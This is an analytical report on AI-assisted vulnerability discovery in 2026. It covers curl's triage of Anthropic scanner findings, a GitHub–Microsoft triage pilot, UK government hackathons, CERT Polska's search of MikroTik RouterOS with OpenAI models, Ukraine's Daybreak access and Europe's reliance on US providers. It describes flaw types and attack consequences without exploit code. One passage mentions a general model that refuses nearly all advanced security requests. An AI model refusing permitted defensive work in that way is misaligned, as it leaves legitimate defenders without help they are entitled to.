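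On 26 October curl changed its rules to cope. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly and to keep only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. The change gives up coordinated disclosure for most flaws, so attackers can read about them before a patch exists, but it also lets anyone help fix them. Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* that volunteers were picking up public bug reports and proposing fixes. Public reporting is sensible for minor flaws if the first severity rating is right and nobody finds a way to combine two minor flaws into a serious attack.

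The most recent detailed breakdown, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), covers a single batch of reports. curl had enrolled in a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In most of their verdicts on the 45, the maintainers judged the finding real but not a security problem.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
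|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last of these proposed a patch that would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability it warned about. This is a good reason to read AI-written patches before installing them.

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real bugs, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The EU's 95% may count any real bug as a success. The share of vulnerabilities was below curl's average for 2026, but curl is an unusually hard target, so the scanner might do better elsewhere.

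### The load on other maintainers

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, was getting about 70 security reports and enquiries a month by August, up from about nine, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, said in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same tools and reporting the same flaws. Duplicate reports take up maintainers' time even when they are accurate.

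Most projects have fewer people than curl to share the work. Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers, according to a report covered in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026). In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, October 2026).

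That survey found that large projects suffer most from "AI slop", while Stenberg says the slop has gone. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as slop. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) declines to call reports slop when they are typically correct, "even if much too wordy", and argues that curl cannot ignore them because real flaws leave users vulnerable no matter who or what found them. Some of curl's maintainers also sell support for it, so they have a contractual duty to keep it secure, whereas a volunteer with no such customers could more easily walk away.

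By early November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked only 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security vendor VulnCheck. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The number of fixes is probably too low, because VulnCheck also counted 442 CVE records that it could attribute to Anthropic, and projects normally publish such a record once a fix is available. Even 442 fixes would be only about 1% of the findings.

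Companies and governments have begun to pay for repair as well as discovery. Poireault counts at least five industry coalitions announced within two months, including Akrites at the Linux Foundation and Lightwell at IBM and Red Hat. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Chainguard, the company behind another coalition, said banks had brought it flaws that they had found with frontier models and were "not equipped to fix".

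### How GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's open-source code, tried to check AI bug findings for maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, announced on 17 November that a pilot with Microsoft had turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

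The pilot shares its name with MDASH, a Microsoft tool that InfoQ (2026) described in May. In the Microsoft tool, separate AI agents scan code, debate and validate their findings, remove duplicates and try to exploit what is left. Microsoft said the tool had found 96% of the known past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of those in another. These figures measure recall, but some of the old flaws may have been in the models' training data.

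In the pilot, a Microsoft security model called MAI Cyber did the first scan. GitHub's Security Lab then removed duplicates. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked the remaining findings by hand, dropped those they could not confirm and worked out a specific fix for each of the others. The maintainers heard about the findings only after this review.

商傳媒 does not break the reduction down by stage, so duplicates and false alarms cannot be counted separately. "Thousands" implies at least 2,000 findings, of which no more than one in 20 became a report. Many of the others may have been repeats of real flaws, since a model can describe the same flaw in a dozen ways. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At that pace, 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read, compared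 with 50 to 99 hours for the checked reports.

The researchers spent about two days on each project and sent it 16 or 17 reports on average. That is about an hour per report if one person did the checking, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked on every project for both days. Microsoft can spare that much time in either case, but seven hours per report would be far too much for a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings.

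By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes were in an official release that ordinary users could install. The number was this low even though conditions were favourable, as each report included a proposed fix and all six projects were in a GitHub funding programme. The pilot was still recent, however, and the figures are harder to judge without the dates on which GitHub sent the reports. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that repair depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

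### The UK government's search of its own code

The UK government searched code that its own departments had published and could repair, which made its task easier in one respect. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the science department, ran weekly in-person hackathons for a month with nine government organisations, which it has not named. Specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre and the UK's AI Security Institute worked alongside these organisations, according to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

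The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each codebase through six agents in turn, each challenging the one before. One finding lost its high rating when an agent found that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line before the team raised an alarm. Another team ran ordinary scanners first, then had a model follow up the results by reading the source code and working out whether several small weaknesses could be combined into an attack. A third department wrote down the steps of a large audit as reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so that different people would search the same way.

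The teams reported 407 findings. In one of the worst, a stranger could post a comment on a proposed code change, and part of the comment would run as a command on the machine that builds and tests the software. The stranger could then have stolen the passwords stored on that machine and perhaps altered the code of an important digital service. GitHub has protections against unknown contributors who propose changes, but they did not apply here because a comment started the process.

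It is unclear how many of the 407 findings the departments fixed. The case study says that they fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings, but it gives no total. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) opens by saying that the government "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities", which goes further than the case study supports. Some of the findings were already known and covered by other safeguards, so far fewer than 407 may have needed fixing.

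The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time, which almost certainly cost more. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate by Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. Contrast sells security products and has an interest in making raw AI scans look wasteful, but even at three minutes per finding, the review would have cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

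The UK's approach would suit software that NATO wrote itself. For commercial products on its network, NATO would have to wait for the vendor's patch, like any other customer, and then install it.

### Ninety days to install a patch

A patch protects a system only once it is installed. In November, ENISA reported that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed needed more than three months to patch critical systems. These providers run systems for other organisations, Zorz reports, so one slow provider can leave many customers exposed. Once a flaw is public, an attacker may need only days, or even minutes, to exploit it. The same survey found that 43% of the providers had not assessed their own security in a full year.

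Suppose it takes 30 days to find a flaw and such a provider then needs 90 days to get the patch installed, for a total exposure of 120 days. If a model cuts discovery to one day, the total falls only to 91 days.

| Days to find the flaw | Days to patch it | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 120 |
| 1 | 90 | 91 |
| 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 1 | 45 | 46 |

Halving the patching time saves 45 days, while making discovery 30 times faster saves 29, so a provider in this position should spend additional money on patching first.

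Patching is slow partly because modern programs contain many open-source components, each of which needs its own patch and release, often in sequence. Zorz (2026) explains this in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, an account of a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery. If a payroll program uses a reporting tool that uses a flawed image library, the library must be fixed and released first, then the reporting tool, then the payroll program. If each team takes a month, the whole process takes about 90 days. The vast majority of open-source applications come without a list of their components, so a provider may not know that it runs the flawed library.

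ENISA expects that some critical service providers may have to let software install patches automatically because internal approval takes too long. That could remove much of the delay, but an update could break a system that people depend on. Providers can reduce this risk by updating a small group of machines first and making sure they can quickly restore the old version. AI-written patches would also need checking, which could cause further delays.

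### Whether faster discovery can leave users worse off

The fall from 120 days to 91 may overstate the benefit, because perhaps nobody knows about the flaw during the 30 days of searching, while a later report or patch can reveal it to attackers. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, and that keeping a report private therefore protects users less than it used to. For 41 of the 55 flaws fixed in the GitHub pilot, the fix had not reached an official release by 15 November. If those fixes were already visible in the projects' public code, an attacker could study them before users could install them.

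The reply is that attackers have similar tools and will find many of the same flaws anyway, so leaving a flaw alone is safe only until an attacker looks for it. Stenberg wrote that someone else would probably have reported Anthropic's 45 findings if curl had not asked for the scan. The Association for Computing Machinery paper supports this view, arguing that restricting the best security models to trusted users is unlikely to help because general models keep getting stronger.

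Which side is right depends on how many flaws attackers would find by themselves and how fast users patch. Suppose a program has ten flaws and its users take 90 days to install patches. If defenders publish patches for all ten, attackers can use each flaw for up to 90 days, or 900 flaw-days in total. If defenders don't search, and attackers find two of the flaws and use each for a year before anyone notices, the total is 730, so searching has made these users slightly worse off. But if attackers would have found six, the total without a search is 2,190 flaw-days, and searching is clearly worthwhile. If users install patches in 30 days, the total with a search is at most 300 flaw-days, so searching is worthwhile even if attackers would have found only one flaw and used it for 365 days.

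Attackers' models are improving, which is a reason to search for flaws. There is also little sign so far that the large number of disclosures has led to widespread attacks on the disclosed flaws. VulnCheck had identified attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it attributed to Anthropic. This is only moderately reassuring, because some attacks go unnoticed for months and many of the flaws were probably minor. The danger is greatest for users whose providers take three months to patch, and these users usually have no say in when a flaw becomes public.

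Finders can reduce that danger by sending the most serious flaws first, with a tested fix, at a pace the maintainers can keep up with. Sending forty-five reports in one email is a poor way to report flaws, even when the maintainers asked for the scan.

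## Six flaws in MikroTik routers found with Poland's CERT

CERT Polska's work on MikroTik routers is the best-documented case in OpenAI's announcement. The flaws have public identifiers, and both CERT Polska and MikroTik have published their own accounts.

CERT Polska, Poland's first computer emergency response team, has operated since 1996 within NASK, a national research institute. It carries out some of NASK's duties under Polish cybersecurity law. MikroTik, a Latvian company, makes network equipment that runs the RouterOS operating system.

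A router passes traffic between a local network and the internet, so whoever controls it can harm everyone on that network. Malwarebytes' *MikroTik router flaws allow takeover without a password* warns that an intruder may capture or redirect traffic, or use the router to attack other devices on the network. At a small clinic, for example, an intruder could send staff to a fake copy of the laboratory's website even if every computer was fully patched. A hijacked router can also be used to harm people outside the network. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ разобрал патч MikroTik за час и нашёл полный вход без пароля* that attackers kept control of some MikroTik routers for years after the company had fixed the flaws they used, and later used those routers in large-scale attacks.

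### How the team searched RouterOS

It is unclear why the team chose RouterOS. Its first notice, CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026), gives no reason. According to Lutra Security's *SSH Pre-Authentication Rekey State Bypass in MikroTik RouterOS* (2026), the team reserved an identifier for one of the flaws on 29 July. The earliest known attacks came five weeks later, so the search was probably not a response to them. NASK was already interested in the method. In May, CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) described a system the institute was building to analyse code and generate tests by itself.

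The team used GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it received through OpenAI's Government and Trust Agency Collaboration programme. CERT Polska does not mention Daybreak in the notice, and it is unclear how the two programmes are related. A separate route for governments might explain why the Red level is listed on Daybreak's help page as available only to businesses.

The researchers first built an isolated laboratory, prepared documentation on how RouterOS is organised and wrote rules for safe testing. Antipov reports that the laboratory had 40 virtual machines (simulated computers) and 24 releases of RouterOS. One of those releases came out with the patches in September, so these totals include some work done after the original search.

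AI agents created and reset the machines, compared versions of RouterOS, studied its compiled code and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. They also read the public standards for network protocols. This search included tests on running software, unlike the EU review, which apparently covered only source code.

According to CERT Polska, one particularly effective approach was for the agents to treat a protocol as a series of stages and check what happened when a stage was missing, repeated or out of order. A tester could examine a ticket machine the same way, by asking for the ticket before paying or cancelling halfway through. Even eight stages can occur in 40,320 orders, so an agent that works through the night has a large advantage over a person.

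The researchers chose which areas to search and supervised the agents. They required every suspected flaw to be reproduced on a running RouterOS system and again on a clean machine. They also ran negative controls, tests that should fail. For example, if a script reports that it has read a protected file, a researcher can run it again with the file removed. If it still reports success, the script is wrong and the flaw may not exist. Finally, the researchers assessed how much harm each flaw could do.

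Zorz writes that the researchers checked findings on "real systems". Going by Antipov's description, these were virtual machines running genuine RouterOS software, not routers in use. Testing this way was sensible because a crash would not disconnect anyone, but it could miss problems that occur only on particular hardware.

### The six flaws and their severity

The table's flaw types and version numbers come from CERT Polska's vulnerability list (2026), and the plain descriptions come from MikroTik's *September 2026 vulnerability* (2026). Three of the scores come from CERT Polska's first notice, and the Dutch cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL (2026), lists them under version 4 of the CVSS severity scale. The fourth score, from CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-67279*, uses the older version 3.1. SSH is a standard way to log in to a machine remotely.

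| Identifier | Type of flaw and consequence | Score out of 10 | Affected RouterOS versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-67276 | Faulty signature check; an attacker could log in over SSH as another user under certain conditions | 9.2 | 7.9 up to 7.23.4; 7.24 up to 7.24.2 |
| CVE-2026-67277 | Missing login check in the speed-test service; an attacker could crash the router or read small parts of its memory | 8.8 | 6.0.0 up to 6.49.21; 7.0.0 up to 7.23.4; 7.24 up to 7.24.2 |
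| CVE-2026-67278 | Faulty signature check; the router could accept a forged certificate and trust an impostor | None in the notice | 7.0.0 up to 7.23.6; 7.24 up to 7.24.3 |
| CVE-2026-67279 | Login step not enforced; an attacker could run commands over SSH without logging in | 6.5 (version 3.1) | Same as CVE-2026-67277 |
| CVE-2026-67281 | Memory error in the web interface; an attacker could read files, including ones with passwords | None in the notice | 7.20 up to 7.23.4; 7.24 up to 7.24.2 |
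| CVE-2026-86060 | Faulty handling of usernames; an SSH session could gain full administrator rights | 9.2 | Same as CVE-2026-67277 |

The last version number in each range is the first release with a complete fix, so it is not itself affected.

A severity score can be misleading because it rates one flaw in isolation. CVE-2026-67279 has only a medium score, and CERT Polska did not include it among the three flaws it called most important on 5 September. But together with CVE-2026-86060, it let a stranger take full control of a router, and CERT Polska named the pair MikroTrick. Under curl's new rules, a reporter would post a medium-severity flaw publicly, which would have been a serious mistake here.

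The early accounts also differed on which flaws attackers were using. Malwarebytes named CVE-2026-67276 as one of the pair, but CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026), a technical account of 22 September, named CVE-2026-67279. The American agency CISA added CVE-2026-67277 and CVE-2026-86060 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 10 September, but CVE-2026-67279 only on 25 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mikrotik security advisory (AV26-887)* (2026). The confusion probably did little harm to anyone who updated promptly, because the same releases fixed both flaws in the pair.

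### Attacks, patches and the sixth flaw

CERT Polska reported its findings to MikroTik through coordinated disclosure. MikroTik released the patches on 3 September, sooner than CERT Polska had expected, and held back the details to give people time to update. It also sent a phone alert to users of its app, which it had never done before.

Attacks had begun by 2 September, and MikroTik probably hurried because it knew about them. Its new releases disabled any administrator account called "ops", which the attackers had been creating on routers. CERT Polska took this as a sign that the company knew at least something about the attacks.

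The original search missed CVE-2026-86060. When CERT Polska compared the patched releases with older ones, it noticed a change unrelated to the flaws it had reported. It matched this change to logs that victims had posted online, identified the flaw within an hour and sent MikroTik a working demonstration. By then, attackers had used the flaw and MikroTik had patched it.

OpenAI's six vulnerabilities apparently include five that CERT Polska found by searching and one that it worked out from a patch and traces of attacks. MikroTik's bulletin, however, attributes all six to "the original report". CERT Polska's account is more detailed, and the identifiers are consistent with it, since five have numbers from 67276 to 67281 and the sixth is 86060.

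CERT Polska published its notice on 5 September, earlier than planned. Other people had already reconstructed some of the flaws by comparing the old and new releases, so waiting longer would mainly have left administrators uninformed. The team left out exploit code and details that would help someone automate attacks.

In that notice CERT Polska wrote that the patches "prevent the observed attacks", but did not explain who had tested this or how. The claim is credible because the team had a working demonstration and a laboratory with both patched and unpatched releases, so it could have run the attack on each.

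The claim does not cover all six flaws. The first patch for CVE-2026-67278, the forged-certificate flaw, was incomplete, as Robert Żegleń reported to CERT Polska. On 6 October MikroTik asked users who had updated in September to update again. OpenAI's summary, as Zorz relays it, is accurate about the observed attacks but could leave readers thinking that all the fixes worked the first time.

A patch also doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who is already inside. MikroTik's releases check for some known traces of a break-in, but a router can pass this check and still be compromised. CERT Polska advises owners who find signs of an intrusion to isolate the router, save its logs, restore the factory settings and change every password and key.

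### How many routers were exposed

On 5 September the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices that accepted SSH connections from the internet. The foundation said it did not check whether they were vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication*. Some owners had probably installed the patches by then, so fewer devices may have been open to MikroTrick from the internet.

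RouterOS blocks such connections from the internet by default, so the owners of most devices in the count had probably changed the settings. This is consistent with MikroTik's statement that most configurations were not at risk. But the scan did not cover every danger. An intruder already inside an office network could reach a router that Shadowserver could not see, and CVE-2026-67278 concerns connections that the router itself makes to other servers.

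*Critically vulnerable MikroTik devices can be compromised with a single HTTP request* (Naprys, 2026) gives a much larger figure, 3.5 million exposed devices, but for a later flaw. Censys' *Oct 5 Advisory* (2026) also describes a critical flaw outside the six, CVE-2026-84411, in the web management service. Unless a recent update introduced this flaw, CERT Polska's search either missed it or did not cover the part of RouterOS that contained it. The six confirmed flaws are therefore not evidence that RouterOS is now safe.

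Neither CERT Polska nor MikroTik says in its notices how many devices have been patched, and that number cannot be worked out from Shadowserver's count. They also do not say how many routers were hijacked, although CERT Polska traced the successful attacks it had seen to a single internet address. Repeated scans that recorded each device's RouterOS version would show how quickly owners were patching, at least for devices that reveal their version.

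### How to credit the models and the researchers

The accounts credit people and AI differently. OpenAI says its models helped to find the flaws. CERT Polska says its team discovered them using the models, and its vulnerability list names one researcher, Sławomir Rozbicki. The headline of Antipov's article credits AI alone with the hour's work on MikroTik's patch, but the article describes a team whose agents did much of the analysis.

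CERT Polska's account deserves the most weight because its team did the work and does not sell AI models. It wrote that the most labour-intensive parts were preparing the laboratory and background material, choosing where to look, and verifying the results. It said the models "significantly accelerated" the analysis but did not replace those stages.

This doesn't show that the models contributed little, because the faster they do the analysis, the larger the share of the remaining work that falls to people. For example, if preparation and checking take people 20 days with or without AI, and the analysis takes 60 days by hand but five with agents, then people's work makes up 80% of a 25-day project, even though the agents have saved 55 days.

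The models may equally well have saved much less time. CERT Polska published no comparison with a search done without AI, and an experienced researcher might have found the same flaws almost as quickly. The attackers found both halves of MikroTrick before the patches came out, and nobody has shown whether they used AI.

Credit for finding a flaw can't be fairly divided by percentage between a researcher and an AI agent. If the researcher decides to examine the login process and the agent then finds the one faulty sequence among thousands, the search might have failed if either had been missing. An agency considering the same models would learn more from measuring how many more flaws its staff find with them, and how much sooner.

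A detailed record of the search would help answer part of that question. For each flaw, it should show who suggested the area, what the researcher had told the agent beforehand, and whether a person or the agent first noticed the strange behaviour. It should also include the false leads, the hours people worked and the tokens the agents used. If Rozbicki had asked an agent to test the exact step that turned out to be faulty, the agent would deserve less credit than if it had picked that step from hundreds itself.

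Even a complete record wouldn't show what the team would have found without AI. To learn that, CERT Polska could give two groups of similar researchers four weeks with the same unfamiliar router software and laboratory, and let only one group use AI models. It would need to repeat the trial on several products, because one group might get lucky.

A cheaper test would be to give GPT-5.5-Cyber an old version of RouterOS and the team's background material, but no internet access and no hints about where to look. OpenAI released the model months before the flaws became public, so they should not be in its training data. If the model found three of the five flaws again, the researchers' choice of where to look would seem less important. The test would need to happen before OpenAI retires the model's preview in February 2027.

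## Ukraine and other national agencies with access

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's Sasha Baker and Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, Dmytro Kushneruk, announced the offer of Daybreak access to Ukraine on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. OpenAI's models are meant to help protect Ukrainian civilian systems that are under attack. CERT Polska, by contrast, searched router software in a closed laboratory, where crashes did not disconnect any users.

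### What Ukraine receives

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is OpenAI's partner, but the planned users are vetted teams responsible for critical systems, according to Antipov's article on OpenAI and Ukraine. It is unclear how many teams there are, or whether they work for the state or for companies such as phone operators.

The list of protected systems is equally vague. UNITED24 Media's *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak Cyber Tool to Defend Critical Infrastructure From Cyberattacks*, which draws on BBC reporting, mentions hospitals and power plants. OpenAI referred to "civilian infrastructure" and gave hospital systems, energy and telecommunications as examples of what attackers had hit. Those examples do not necessarily show what the arrangement covers.

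Antipov describes four tasks for the models: finding weak points in networks, checking whether an attacker could exploit them, preparing patches and analysing large volumes of logs. The first three reduce the number of ways into a network, while log analysis helps defenders notice an intruder who has already got in.

OpenAI is also supplying training and technical support, which could resemble its work in America. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among American state and local bodies. The pilot combines access with guided training and hands-on help in checking and ranking findings and coordinating repairs. Help with repairs would probably be most useful to Ukraine, since curl and the GitHub pilot both had more confirmed flaws than people to fix them.

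The access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a BBC report cited in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026). Sol is a general model that refuses nearly all requests for advanced work, even without the usual screening. With Sol alone, Ukrainian teams could review code and sort logs, but the model would often refuse to help them prove that several small flaws can be combined to break into a system. They may have access to more than Sol, because Antipov writes that they will receive OpenAI's "cyber models".

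If Ukraine pays nothing, OpenAI presumably bears the cost. On 3 September, OpenAI said it intended to extend its $1 billion subsidy scheme from the United States to partner countries "in the coming weeks". The Ukrainian offer came 20 days later and is probably part of that scheme, although the 3 September post does not mention Ukraine. OpenAI wanted defenders to use up the subsidy by early March 2027. Ukraine will need to know who pays after that, because a hospital that relies on an agent to monitor its logs can't easily go back to reading them by hand.

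Antipov reports that Kushneruk called the cooperation with OpenAI two-way, with Ukrainian teams contributing experience of attacks that a laboratory could hardly reproduce. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the BBC that technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly because an active war gives them valuable data and intelligence. It is unclear what information the Ukrainian teams will share. A record of how an intruder moved through a power company's network could help OpenAI build better defensive tools, but it would also reveal the network's layout.

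MacColl thought Daybreak would be useful, but pointed out that Ukraine already had AI tools from other companies, including Google. Daybreak may therefore help Ukraine much less than it would if the country had no AI tools.

### Nearly 6,000 incidents in a year

CERT-UA, Ukraine's national response team, handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. In September 2026, Kushneruk cited about 6,000 serious attacks a year, but an incident can be as small as one infected laptop, so not every incident is a serious attack. Kushneruk's number looks like the 2025 total, rounded, so it doesn't show whether attacks increased in 2026.

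CERT-UA's incident count would be a poor way to judge Daybreak. If the models help teams notice intrusions they used to miss, the count will rise even as Ukraine becomes safer. Better measures would be the time between a break-in and its discovery, and the number of hours that hospitals and power companies lose to attacks.

In December 2023, intruders gained deep access to the systems of the phone company Kyivstar, damaged thousands of servers and disrupted mobile and internet service for millions of subscribers, Antipov writes. Whether Daybreak could have prevented a similar attack depends on how the intruders got in. If they used a flaw in Kyivstar's software, a search for vulnerabilities might have allowed the company to find and fix it first. If they signed in with an employee's stolen password, no patch would have stopped them, and Kyivstar's best chance would have been to notice in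 its logs that one account was suddenly opening hundreds of servers it had never used before.

UNITED24 Media reports that hackers linked to Russia increasingly use commercial AI models against Ukrainian targets. It cites an espionage operation, disclosed on 10 September, against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. The head start that Daybreak is meant to give defenders is probably smaller in Ukraine than in most countries, because the attackers are well organised and already use AI models.

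Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told the BBC that strengthening Ukraine's capable but heavily burdened defences "could provide a valuable force multiplier". A team with more alerts than it can handle would probably gain most from a model that sorts them.

### Patching systems that have to stay on

Many patches take effect only after a restart, and some systems can't stop for one. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. According to OpenAI, teams found flaws, wrote patches and confirmed them while the water kept running.

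That is encouraging, but a peacetime utility can usually wait for a quiet night and switch to spare equipment. A Ukrainian power company may have lost its spare computer in a missile strike, or may already be using it because the main one is gone.

Suppose such a company has one control computer with a serious flaw. Installing the patch cuts power to a district for 30 minutes, and there is a 2% chance that the patch fails and the outage lasts another 10 hours. The expected outage from patching is therefore 42 minutes. If the chance of an intruder using the flaw is 1% a week, and an attack would cut the power for 48 hours, each week of delay adds an expected outage of 29 minutes. The company can then reasonably wait up to ten days for a convenient moment. If the weekly chance is 5%, as it might be in a war, the expected outage from waiting equals that from patching after only two days.

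AI can reduce the downtime from patching, but not by much in this example. If agents tested the patch on a copy of the system and cut the chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%, the average downtime would fall from 42 minutes to 33. A spare computer that took over during the restart would remove nearly all of it, so new hardware would help this company more than a better model.

When there is no spare, the company can temporarily filter out traffic that would exploit the flaw. For example, if a control computer crashes whenever it receives an overlong message, a firewall can discard such messages before they arrive. A model could draft the firewall rule and test it against a week of recorded traffic to check that it blocks nothing the company needs. An intruder already behind the firewall can still exploit the flaw, but the company can wait for its next planned stop with less risk.

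### The line between civilian and military networks

OpenAI presents the Ukrainian arrangement as civilian. The civilian limit seems to come from that arrangement rather than Daybreak's general rules, since OpenAI counts defence organisations among Daybreak's approved users, and NATO is one of its best-known customers.

Such a limit is hard to apply to shared infrastructure. A mobile network carries calls from ambulance crews and soldiers, and a patch protects both civilian and military calls.

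OpenAI and the ministry could decide eligibility by ownership, which would admit a phone company and exclude an army unit. Ownership is easy to check, but if the phone company also runs a separate network for the army, that network would qualify too. Deciding by use would exclude that network and could admit a military hospital that treats civilians. This would be closer to what most people mean by civilian defence, but OpenAI would have to trust the teams to describe each system honestly. A sensible compromise would be to approve named systems one by one and accept that soldiers benefit from some of them.

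A harder problem arises when a team finds a flaw in a product that both sides use. A team reviewing a hospital's routers might find a way to take over a model that Russian military offices might also use. If the team tells the manufacturer, the patch will protect the hospital and eventually the Russian offices. If it tells only Ukraine's armed forces, they gain a way into the Russian offices' networks, but hospitals with those routers stay exposed until someone else reports the flaw.

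Ukraine could try to protect its own hospitals quietly while keeping the flaw secret for military use. A country under attack has an understandable reason to want this, but it would turn a civilian programme into a supplier for a military one and leave other countries' hospitals exposed. Daybreak's ban on attacking other people's systems does not clearly stop a team from passing on what it has learned. Requiring teams to report every such flaw to the manufacturer within, say, seven days would make the programme's civilian purpose much easier to believe.

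### What a stolen list of flaws would be worth

Searching for vulnerabilities produces a list of unpatched flaws, and Russia would want Ukraine's list. Its length depends on how quickly teams find and fix flaws. If they confirm five a day and each takes 40 days to fix, the list will settle at about 200. If AI raises the rate to 20 a day and repairs still take 40 days, the list will grow to about 800. Cutting the repair time to ten days would bring it back to about 200.

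Russian hackers can search open-source programs for flaws themselves, so part of the list would only save them time. They would gain more from learning which hospital runs which unpatched program, and most from working demonstrations they could use the same day. Teams can limit the damage by storing organisations' names separately from the technical details and by deleting each demonstration once everyone has installed the patch. A hospital near the front should hold only its own part of the list, because soldiers who capture a laptop may also capture the security key that unlocks it.

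OpenAI may also hold a copy, unless the ministry has arranged for the company not to keep the ministry's data. A copy abroad is safe from missiles and advancing troops, but it gives hackers another target.

Antipov reports Daybreak's usual safeguards, such as vetting and a restriction to authorised systems. These mostly address misuse by the Ukrainian teams. Theft by an enemy is at least as serious a danger in a war, and the ministry could describe in general terms how it guards against theft without making it easier.

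OpenAI wrote in September that it "will offer" Ukraine access. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026) reports that the ministry was using Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure by 17 November. It relays OpenAI's account and mentions no results. Eight weeks is a short time to train teams, find flaws and repair them, so the lack of results is not yet a bad sign.

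### Access in France, Germany and Poland

Much less is public about the other national agencies. Stan reports that OpenAI said on 23 September that defenders in France, Germany, Poland and other European countries already used its cyber models. "Defenders" could mean private companies as well as public agencies, so the statement does not prove that each country's national agency had access by then. In November OpenAI referred specifically to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, so those agencies had access by 17 November.

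| Country | Agency | Had access by | Known use | Confirmation beyond OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | ANSSI, according to Zorz | 17 November | None described | None in the press reports |
| Germany | Not named; probably the BSI, the federal information security office | 17 November | None described | None in the press reports |
| Poland | Probably CERT Polska | Late July, if the models found the first numbered flaw | Search of MikroTik's router software | CERT Polska's own notices |

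Poland is the only one of the three whose agency has given its own account, in CERT Polska's notices about MikroTik. CERT Polska reserved an identifier on 29 July, which suggests that its access began before OpenAI announced anything about Ukraine.

The press reports on France and Germany all rely on OpenAI, and they leave out when access began, which models the agencies received and who pays. "Access" could also cover different kinds of work. ANSSI might be searching the software that French ministries run, which could mean sending government code to OpenAI. Or a few of its researchers might be testing the models on public code to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. A careful agency would want to know that even if it never planned to use the models for its own defence. Another government should not treat ANSSI's name on OpenAI's list as a recommendation without knowing which kind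 of work it is doing.

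## Europe's dependence on American suppliers of cyber AI

European agencies can use OpenAI's cyber models only as long as OpenAI and the US government let them. The best-documented case of this dependence is ENISA's experience with Mythos 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The agency waited more than three months for access that Anthropic had already offered, and during that time the US government barred all foreigners from using the model.

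### Why ENISA waited for Mythos 5

Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model after meeting the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA was to be the first EU agency in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

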